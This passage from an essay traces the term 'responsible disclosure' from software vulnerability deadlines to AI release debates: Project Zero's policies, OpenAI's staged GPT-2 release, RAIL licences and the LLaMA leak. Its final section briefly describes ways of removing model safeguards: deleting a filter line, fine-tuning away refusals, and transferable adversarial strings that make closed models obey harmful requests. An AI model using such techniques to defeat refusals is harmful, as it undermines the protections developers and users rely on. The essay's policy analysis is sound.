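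Moussouris also mentioned that a draft standard at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had changed its title from "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure" to "Vulnerability Disclosure". She took this as a sign that researchers, vendors and policy makers all found the old term subjective. The title change alone is weak evidence for that. The vendors' group OIS had already dropped the word from a title, and its critics still objected.

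### A flaw that takes 120 days to fix

Suppose a researcher reports a critical flaw on day 0, and the vendor works on it steadily and releases a patch on day 120. The rules permit publishing the details on very different days.

| Rule | Earliest publication of details |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Day 0 |
| Google's rule for flaws under attack | Day 7 |
| Google's 2010 limit for critical flaws | Day 60 |
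| Google's later 90-day rule | Day 90 |
| Responsible disclosure as most vendors defined it | Day 120 |
| Microsoft's coordinated disclosure | Day 120, or earlier if attacks begin |
| The 2002 draft | Day 120, or up to day 150 if the vendor asks for a grace period |

The last row applies only if the vendor has kept the reporter informed. If the vendor had stopped answering, the reporter could have announced the flaw much earlier through a coordinator. Google's later rule also had a 14-day grace period, but Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* explained that it covered only patches that would arrive by day 104, so it doesn't help here.

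A researcher who publishes on day 90 has followed Google's rule exactly. Most vendors in 2010 would have said she published 30 days early and exposed their customers. A strict believer in full disclosure would say she published 90 days late, because she left users unable to protect themselves for three months. People who call her responsible or irresponsible are showing which rule they prefer and saying very little about her.

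### Project Zero's deadlines

Google made its deadlines routine through Project Zero, a team it set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In February 2015, after publishing unpatched flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, it softened the rule. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that deadlines would no longer fall on weekends or public holidays, and that vendors could have a 14-day extension if they had scheduled a patch within that time. Some vendors issue patches only once a month, so a deadline could expire two days before the monthly release.

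Until 2020, if a vendor fixed a flaw quickly, Google's Project Zero might publish the details quickly too. In a trial that year, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, it waited the full 90 days by default, even when a patch came out sooner. From 2021 it published the details 30 days after the patch if the vendor met the 90-day deadline. Details of a flaw patched on day 83 would then come out on day 113, but details of one that took 120 days to patch would come out on day 90. The extra month gave customers time to install the patch and rewarded vendors for being on time.

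Vendors usually met the deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), in a list of questions and answers updated in July 2025, counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline. It had published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5 percent in time. Since the 14-day grace period began in 2015, the figure was 96.9 percent, including fixes made during the grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days, about 85 percent, and another 238 during the grace period. Google granted longer exceptions in only ten cases. The best known was Spectre and Meltdown, a set of design flaws in processors, which it published after 216 days.

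The team compared this with its researchers' experience before Project Zero. For more than a decade they had let vendors set the date, and many fixes took over six months or never came. Under deadlines, one vendor responded 40 percent faster over a seven-year period and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. This is better evidence than either side had in 2001, but Google collected it without a comparison group, and vendors also changed how they built and tested software in those years. The team acknowledged that some vendors put its reports ahead of other people's, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws without a deadline.

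In July 2025 the team began announcing each report about a week after making it. Willis (2025) said the announcements would name the vendor, the product and the deadline, but give no technical details. Their main purpose was to help companies that build other firms' components into their products. A chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers who use its chips have passed it on to their customers, and phone makers who see an early announcement know to ask for the fix. Willis expected some extra attention to unfixed flaws but thought the announcements wouldn't help attackers, who learn little from hearing that a complicated product has a flaw.

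Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but feared that announcements with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also objected that Google isn't neutral, since it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

The public list of reports is a partial answer to him, because it includes Google's own failures. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, as of 3 November 2026, showed 57 resolved reports from that year, three of them resolved after day 90. Another six flaws were overdue and still unfixed. Five of those were in Google's own Pixel phones and Android system, and two of the five had been waiting for 231 days. *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows seven Windows flaws that Microsoft fixed between day 92 and day 103, late but inside the grace period. The slowest fixes with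 a recorded time took 199 to 201 days and were for BigWave, a video component in Pixel phones. Google's deadlines haven't made its own products quick to fix.

On 13 November 2026 the team replaced this arrangement with a simpler one. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The new policy drops the grace period and the extra month for installing patches. Her main reason was AI's effect on how quickly flaws are found and exploited. Her other reason was that the team now reports too many flaws to negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. Vendors can still ask for earlier publication, and the team may still make rare exceptions for hardware. Google's separate rule still covers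 flaws already under attack.

### The case against a fixed date

Vendors' oldest objection is that a rushed patch can itself cause damage. In *BH Landscape* (2010), Microsoft's security response team wrote that it had to protect nearly a billion systems and argued that "it isn't all about time-to-fix". Moussouris likewise argued that if an update failed in 1 percent of tests, the failure could affect millions of customers. Readers of Google's 2010 post added that equipment in critical infrastructure may need recertification after any change, and that most home users would never see a warning on a security mailing list.

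Google's team accepted that testing is slow and painful, so they limited the 60-day deadline to critical flaws and allowed longer for design errors. Project Zero's single deadline for all flaws is harder to defend on those grounds. Silvanovich defended it by arguing that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is a good reason not to assume that a minor flaw will stay secret, but it doesn't show that difficult and easy fixes should have the same deadline.

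A deadline can also expose users to a flaw they have no way to patch. Google Project Zero replied that its unpatched disclosures made little difference to attackers in the short term. It argued that a typical report covered one link in a chain of flaws, so building a working attack from it took skill and money, and anyone with enough of both could find another way in. It added that patches tended to arrive soon after a missed deadline. This reply doesn't cover cases like Ormandy's in 2010, when his posting included a complete attack and criminals were soon using the flaw. The reply is also less convincing now, because the team assumes in its own 2026 policy that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit almost at once. If they can, they should have little trouble doing the same with a detailed report.

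Before the 2026 change, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports most often. They worried that an immediate cut to the deadline would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that strict deadlines would make them fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more dangerous ones, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich responded with the gradual schedule, which she described as challenging but realistic. This addresses the concern about vendors giving up, provided they can speed up by 2028. The team had earlier suggested that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to return to ranking flaws by impact. But if every flaw had the same deadline, a vendor short of staff would still have to choose which to fix first, and might go by due date instead of impact.

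### What "coordinated" takes for granted

The new name, "coordinated disclosure", also carries an assumption. It implies that the finder and vendor act together, so a finder who sets a publication date alone seems to have broken the rules, even if she told the vendor the date three months in advance. Google Project Zero went further and described coordinated disclosure as resting on the idea that publishing before a fix needlessly exposes users, "and so the vendor should always set the time frame". On that reading, the vendor can veto publication, as it could under the old name.

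In the version of its page that separates the two terms, CERT/CC allowed that coordination might end in full disclosure if the parties couldn't agree on a timetable. A vendor who knows that the finder can then publish without its agreement has a reason to bargain. Microsoft's 2010 policy gave the finder much less freedom. Microsoft was willing to work with supporters of full disclosure, but it accepted early publication only if attacks occurred, and even then it expected the finder to coordinate publication as closely as possible.

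Still, "coordinated" is easier to argue with than "responsible". If a researcher gives notice, the vendor refuses to set a date and she publishes without its agreement, she can accurately admit that the disclosure was uncoordinated and explain why. Under the old name, she would first have had to deny being irresponsible.

It is hard to tell whether the change of name made early publication easier to defend in practice. Google had proposed its deadlines two days before Microsoft changed the word, while the old name was still standard, and a company of Google's size could withstand criticism that might have lost an independent researcher work. Microsoft's change is therefore a weaker test of the name's effect than it appears, even though Microsoft by its own account kept most of the policy. Project Zero's later success with deadlines probably owed more to its staff, money and long run of serious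 findings than to Microsoft's new name for the practice.

The term "responsible disclosure" remained in use. In a note added to its 2010 post in May 2021, Google called its own policy "responsible" disclosure, although its researchers had complained about the word in 2010. Schneier used the phrase again in August 2025, writing that Project Zero was "pushing the envelope of responsible disclosure". Project Zero published on a fixed date without the vendor's consent, a practice most vendors in 2010 would have called irresponsible.

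## GPT-2 in 2019: a security term applied to an AI model

Microsoft dropped the term "responsible disclosure" in 2010. In 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI applied it to GPT-2, a text-writing model trained to predict the next word on 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a sentence or two for several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, announced that OpenAI was releasing a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withholding the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

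OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It said it wasn't sure that withholding the full model was the right decision. It knew other researchers could build a copy, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but gave no date for releasing the full model.

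Many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, partly because a few news outlets had tried the model first (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Others suggested that the company rename itself "ClosedAI".

### Four releases in nine months

In May OpenAI announced a "staged release", in which it would publish progressively larger versions of GPT-2 and look for harm after each one. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights.

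| 2019 | Largest version released | Share of full size | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector and an updated report |

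OpenAI originally listed the three smaller GPT-2 models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported the final release the day it happened. Other organisations had released larger models by then, but OpenAI completed its staged release to give the field a full test case of the process.

Four institutions studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2. Cornell University tested whether readers believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could detect its output. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) summarises OpenAI's contract with these partners. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it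 and get written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The contract greatly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partners' unlimited. If "responsible" means answerable for harm, the partners took on more responsibility than OpenAI did.

Cornell's volunteers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI cited the small increase over the 774-million version as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, because OpenAI itself had published the 774-million version in August. If a developer releases a model in enough stages, each stage will look like a small addition to the one before.

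Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies and got it to produce propaganda for each. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch, so OpenAI's warning had apparently drawn some of the interest the company was worried about. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. Governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe than forum users.

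By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to publish a full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and other researchers. He stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2 itself, but now thought researchers needed to be able to delay a release without ridicule before someone built a truly dangerous model. His copy had turned out weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released, so little was lost by withholding it.

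Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of the computing at about $50,000 and reported that the copy did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. The two students had never worked on language models before. They had tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about the model but could not reach them. Solaiman and colleagues complained that they could rarely find out how other people's replications were going.

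### No vendor, no patch, no date

Later in February, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told OpenAI to stop comparing its decision to responsible disclosure. It argued that the aim in security is always to publish within a reasonable time, whereas OpenAI had no date or plan for publishing. It also said OpenAI had no vendor to notify, because the weakness was in society, which had to know about the problem to deal with it. It added that no finite delay would reduce the danger, which would only grow as powerful institutions built their own copies.

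EFF was right that OpenAI had set no release date, although OpenAI did eventually publish the full model. Even in August, OpenAI said only that it planned to release it "in a few months", and that misuse or a partner's findings could change the plan. Nobody outside OpenAI could have held it to a deadline, whereas a vendor that receives a report from Google's Project Zero knows the deadline from the start.

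There was no outside vendor to notify either, though OpenAI did something similar. It talked to companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and its partners worked on defences, but none of them could remove the weakness. OpenAI's position also differed from a security researcher's in a way EFF didn't mention, because OpenAI was both finder and vendor. It had built the model, judged how dangerous it was, chosen who could examine it and set the timetable. An outsider who thought the delay too long could only build a copy, as the Brown students did.

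The closest equivalent to a security patch was software that detects machine-written text. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. On a site that receives a million human-written posts a day, a detector with a 1 percent error rate on those posts would wrongly flag 10,000 of them, compared with 100 at an error rate of 0.01 percent. OpenAI also expected larger models to be harder to detect. It released GPT-2 without a fix because, among other reasons, it had seen little misuse and the model was easy to replicate.

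EFF went too far, however, in suggesting that a delay could achieve nothing. In those nine months OpenAI and its partners measured how convincing GPT-2's text was and how well software could detect it. It is less clear how much of this required keeping the model private, since teams at Facebook and the University of Washington were studying detection with their own models.

EFF had also asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult outsiders before making such decisions. OpenAI partly did both, but it gave access only to four institutions under contract.

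### Arguments for release and for withholding

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000 in computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. The Brown students later arrived at the same $50,000 figure. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but a small research group couldn't. Withholding the model would therefore do little to stop the most dangerous users, while leaving many possible defenders without it.

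Asked whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, Howard answered, "Frankly, I don't know." He expected replication to take at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. He compared an unannounced release to a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has had a chance to fix it, and was reluctant to encourage zero-days in AI.

Gokaslan and Cohen argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text written by such models. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen said that withholding GPT-2 slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's results support their argument only in part. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a smaller model that doesn't generate text, and was trained on samples of GPT-2's output. OpenAI had published such samples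 in May, so defenders could do a good deal without the weights. But the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76 percent on text from a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained further on Amazon reviews. Defenders also need the weights to prepare for attackers who adapt a model in this way.

In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman worried mainly about astroturfing, which means faking public support for a cause. Many fake comments had backed the US telecoms regulator's repeal of net neutrality rules, and people spotted them because their wording was almost identical. GPT-2 could make every comment different at almost no cost. He considered how the internet might adapt and disliked every option. Websites could verify everyone's identity, which would end anonymity, or people could listen only to those they already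 trusted, which would entrench echo chambers.

Zelikman also expected someone to put a copy online within months, and knew that governments and large companies could build their own. He still supported OpenAI because he wanted researchers to practise on a low-stakes case and lawmakers to have some time to respond. He would have preferred a fixed delay if he had believed that any length would give law and research enough time to catch up. EFF also saw no point at which waiting would have achieved its purpose, but took this as a reason to publish at once.

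### Who gains from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposed a way to answer such questions without relying on an analogy. It compares estimates of how much publishing dangerous knowledge would help attackers cause harm and how much it would help defenders prevent it.

Publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves. Defenders also gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. In addition, they need people to work on a solution, and the solution must be effective and easy to spread.

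Shevlane and Dafoe discussed AI research in general and gave no verdict on GPT-2. Applied to its full-size weights, with the help of what OpenAI and the Brown students found, their questions have roughly these answers:

| Question | A software flaw | GPT-2's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Yes, if they had some skill and about $50,000; others would have to wait for someone to publish a copy |
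| Could they use it? | Easily, if someone publishes exploit code | With moderate programming skill, though the text was hard to steer |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | The vendor may not know about this particular flaw | Large platforms could train their own model; small research groups could not |
| Who would work on a solution? | The vendor, who controls the code | Platforms and researchers, none of whom control how people judge what they read |
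| Is there a solution that works? | Usually a patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw | Detectors that miss some text and that attackers can learn to evade |
| Does the solution spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, because each platform must adopt it and readers must change their habits |

The two cases differ most in the last two rows. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In one recent case, criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a habit few would want to give up. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They did not count other benefits of publication,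 such as scientific progress.

Their account of software is somewhat optimistic, since many people are slow to install patches, as Eschelbeck's 2003 figures showed. But automatic updates have helped, and even when patches spread slowly, it is easier to get people to install them than to get people into the habit of doubting what they read.

Shevlane and Dafoe also excluded the popular argument that withholding is pointless because another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask instead what they would like the whole field to do. Under this rule, the Brown students could argue that attackers would train their own models, but not that another laboratory was about to release one. The excluded argument may be reasonable for a single developer, which would give something up and prevent nothing if everyone else published. But if every developer reasons this way,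 none will withhold anything, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Leahy kept his copy private for much the same reason.

### Critics who borrowed from security too

Shevlane and Dafoe found that OpenAI's critics also took their arguments from computer security. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. They defended publishing it by arguing that attackers would build their own, that defenders have to study an attack, and that "security through obscurity" fails. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this made access more important, as in security research. Gokaslan complained that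 OpenAI's delay had lasted several months, whereas security researchers often wait only about one.

EFF did the same to some extent. It rejected the analogy but argued that powerful institutions would reproduce GPT-2 anyway and that people needed information to protect themselves. Supporters of full disclosure had been making both arguments about software since the 1990s.

Terms borrowed from computer security can carry assumptions that don't hold in other fields. Asking how long a developer should wait suggests that something will be ready by the end of the wait, and saying that users should "make decisions for themselves" assumes that they have a decent option. Shevlane and Dafoe described a 2003 case in which a computer scientist applied the habits of security research to locks. He published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, although he knew of no simple fix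 short of replacing the locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but what he did was normal by the standards of security research.

The shared vocabulary focused both sides of the GPT-2 debate on whether attackers already had the knowledge and how long to wait. They spent less time on questions familiar from biology or nuclear research, such as what to do when no good defence exists, though OpenAI's first post had mentioned biotechnology alongside cybersecurity. Shevlane and Dafoe showed that both sides used the same concepts, but not that anyone would have reached a different conclusion with other concepts. The praise implied by "responsible" didn't silence critics, since EFF was attacking the term within weeks.

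### "Responsible publication"

OpenAI soon changed its wording. The February post had already used the phrase "responsible publication" about debates in other fields. In May the company described staged release and sharing with partners as ways to "responsibly publish" GPT-2. By August it was calling the combination a likely "key foundation of responsible publication in AI", and in November it wrote of "responsible publication norms". OpenAI didn't explain the change, so it's unclear whether EFF's criticism prompted it.

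The new name was more accurate because it didn't imply a vendor or a patch, but keeping the word "responsible" still suggested that a laboratory which published everything, as most did, was being careless. "Publication" also covers decisions not to publish. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, described "the pretext problem", in which a company could exaggerate a risk to justify secrecy that suits it commercially. Crootof answered that a company can explain what its system does and why it is withholding it, so that outsiders can criticise a weak excuse, though this works less well when the evidence is in the part the company has withheld.

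Crootof, a law professor, described OpenAI as a "norm entrepreneur", and others followed its example for a while. The AI company Hugging Face held back its largest conversational model, and AI21 Labs released its text generator only in a size similar to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. Grover's builders gave researchers early access and published the largest version months later. The Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups that included OpenAI, started a project called "Responsible Publication Norms for Machine Learning".

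Solaiman and colleagues recommended that developers agree on ways to weigh the risks of publishing, share unreleased models with outside researchers, and tell one another about their plans. They also found that each sharing contract had to be negotiated separately, and suggested vetting researchers once for several models.

These proposals left the developer in charge. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access instead, so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. This addresses EFF's complaint about one organisation judging its own work.

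Staging by size had only limited success. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022, offering its image generator as an online service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. From June 2020, OpenAI controlled access differently, keeping its newer models on its own computers and letting customers use them through an interface, where it could observe what they did. It later reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

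### False alarm or useful practice

OpenAI later joined the critics of its caution over GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, in March 2025, the company said it had once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump, and so had practised by treating weak systems such as GPT-2 with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now preferred "iterative deployment", releasing systems steadily and learning from their use. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi quoted an earlier wording that had called the caution "disproportionate". He warned against concluding that OpenAI had merely looked silly, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

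Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps, with lessons shared at each, was iterative deployment. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but denied that it would have been responsible given what people knew then. By "responsible" he meant careful, and a careful decision can later prove unnecessary. He was more worried that if people remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm, anyone who wanted to delay a later model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

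Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, had partly changed his mind by 2024. Willison (2024) quoted his warning about using "imagined future risks" to justify policy in the present. Clark still stood by the original post's recommendation that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects.

The lack of visible misuse can't settle this argument, because GPT-2 might have been harmless, the delay might have helped, or OpenAI might have missed the misuse. The Brown copy is better evidence, because it was similar in quality and anyone could download it from August 2019, yet no wave of machine-written propaganda followed that autumn. This suggests that the full GPT-2 wasn't very dangerous, at least by then. It is weaker evidence about February, when few people knew that such text was possible.

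It is also hard to show whether staged release was useful. In 2019 Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, thought it had achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. In April 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* concluded that the harms OpenAI had feared never materialised and that staged release didn't catch on. Developers instead tested models and added safeguards before releasing them. The article appeared because Anthropic had just withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* described this as the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2.

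*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* traced Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's "early playbook" but said the caution might be justified. The Decoder thought Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI had offered sample texts and a list of possible misuses, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of serious flaws that its model had found in real software.

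## Open-weight models: both sides claim the word

After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its most capable language models on its own servers. Other developers continued to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Those who wanted to publish such models and those who wanted to withhold them both called their own approach responsible, and one group that published models put the word in the name of a licence.

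### Licences that list forbidden uses

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues pointed out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) that not every research team can afford a custom legal agreement. Without one, a team worried about misuse often had to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested a third option, a licence that forbids particular uses. It was meant to "democratize the definition of responsible use" by letting developers write restrictions that fit their own view of how people should use their systems.

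The RAIL Initiative, founded in 2019, drafted licences along these lines and named them Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, used one for BLOOM, a multilingual language model. BLOOM's users may not, for example, use the model to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether someone will commit a crime. An adapted version of the licence covered the image generator Stable Diffusion.

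The restrictions follow the model from one user to the next. Suppose a start-up downloads a model released under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M, a general-purpose version of BLOOM's licence, trains it further on legal documents and sells access through a website. The start-up can set its own price and most of its own terms, but it must include the use restrictions in its customer contracts as an enforceable provision and notify the people who receive the model. The restrictions therefore bind a law firm that uses the website without ever downloading the model. If the firm later obtains a copy, modifies it and passes it on, the next user has to accept them too. Under the definition in the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a later licence must contain at least the original restrictions, so later users can add restrictions but not remove any. Copyleft software licences spread in much the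 same way, except that they pass on a duty to share the code.

The developer still decides what is responsible. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a user who thinks a forbidden use would be harmless can ask the licensor for permission, and the licensor decides whether to act against violations. The Initiative argued that even an unenforced restriction deters people, because the licensor could always enforce it, but accepted that this might not be enough. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell wondered how much of the point was to express ethical concern rather than to act against unethical uses.

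RAILs spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues found them on 1 percent of licensed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in September 2022 and on 24 percent, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Only the open-source Apache licence was more common, although RAILs ranked fourth by number of downloads. The figures for models overstate how many developers chose a RAIL, because anyone who modified Stable Diffusion and shared the result had to keep the restrictions, and image generators were the most common type of model under these licences.

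About a year later the share had roughly halved. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) put it at 12.1 percent, against 61.5 percent for open-source licences, even though the count now included every licence with use restrictions, including Meta's and Google's. The paper describes adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models (about 78,000 of almost 650,000 licensed models) but not of the share.

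They also found that tools for checking whether users obey the restrictions are "severely lacking". A scanner can detect licensed code in a program, but it can't easily determine what someone is using the program for. Large companies may have the means to investigate, but most of the academics and small teams who relied on the licences as a cheap substitute for lawyers don't.

### Why the Open Source Initiative says no

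BLOOM's users kept asking whether the model was open. The RAIL Initiative responded by calling any RAIL that allows free use and redistribution an "Open RAIL", adding a second favourable word to "Responsible". This brought it into conflict with the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. A RAIL does so by design, and the Open Source Initiative's *Common reasons for rejection of licenses* lists "ethical clauses". Its FAQ also says that a programmer cannot stop "evil people" from using her program.

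The Open Source Initiative (OSI) gave its reasons most fully in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, its rejection of the Llama 2 licence, which also restricts use. OSI argued that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence didn't limit it to the uses its developers had in mind. OSI also argued that Meta's ban on certain uses involving controlled substances and critical infrastructure could block valuable work, and that even a rule that users must obey the law causes trouble, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

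A RAIL's supporters can answer that the licensor may grant exceptions, but the user then needs permission, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) wants to spare her. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, OSI's announcement of a talk it hosted for the other side, gives supporters a better answer, that openness helps people build things but does nothing about the harm that careless or malicious users may do. A French government centre that advises on digital regulation took a similar view, preferring very open models whose licences rule out unethical uses.

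OSI objected that these licences were not open, but it did not dispute the word "responsible". The Free Software Foundation, an older group that campaigns for users' freedom, also challenged the moral claim in the name. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reported in April 2026 that the foundation considers RAILs unethical, because denying people a program also prevents them from using it for the common good.

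### Llama's leak and the senators' letter

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a large language model, to researchers it approved case by case. Within days someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023) they accused Meta of distributing LLaMA in an "unrestrained and permissive manner". This is an odd description of a release to approved researchers, but the senators thought Meta should have foreseen the leak. They found no sign of a meaningful risk assessment, and very little about preventing abuse in what Meta had published. They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need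 of money, while LLaMA wrote it. The comparison was unfair because ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA a raw research model, but people now had the raw model because of the leak.

The senators also conceded that open access lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that keeping AI in a few companies' hands could stifle competition. But they thought closed models were easier to correct, "at least at this stage". They asked what Meta had considered before the release, including whether it could have let researchers use LLaMA through an interface without handing over the weights. The word "responsible" doesn't appear in the letter. Some experts still saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, and Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

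Meta released Llama 2 for general download in July rather than going back to tighter access. It included an acceptable use policy and a "Responsible Use Guide", which advised developers building products on the model about matters such as tuning it for their purpose and filtering its inputs and outputs. The senators had asked what Meta did before releasing a model, whereas "responsible use" is about what other people do afterwards.

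One reasonable argument for dividing the work this way is that a company building a homework helper knows far more about its users than Meta does. But a fraudster can ignore a guide to responsible development, so the guide couldn't address the senators' main worry. The division can also leave gaps. Researchers led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani observed the following year that nobody had settled which safety work belongs to the developer of an open model and which to its users. They recommended that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they are leaving to others.

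### The case for holding some models back

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) starts from the fact that a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. If a company runs a model on its own computers and finds criminals using it, the company can block them, correct the model or switch it off. Once the weights are public, the developer can offer an improved version but can't make anyone adopt it, and the people misusing the old version have the most reason to keep it.

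Users can also remove the safeguards. A user could disable Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. If the developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, a user can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing. With more effort and the right data, the user may be able to give it new dangerous abilities. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the examples, but nobody inspects the ones people use on their own machines.

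Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

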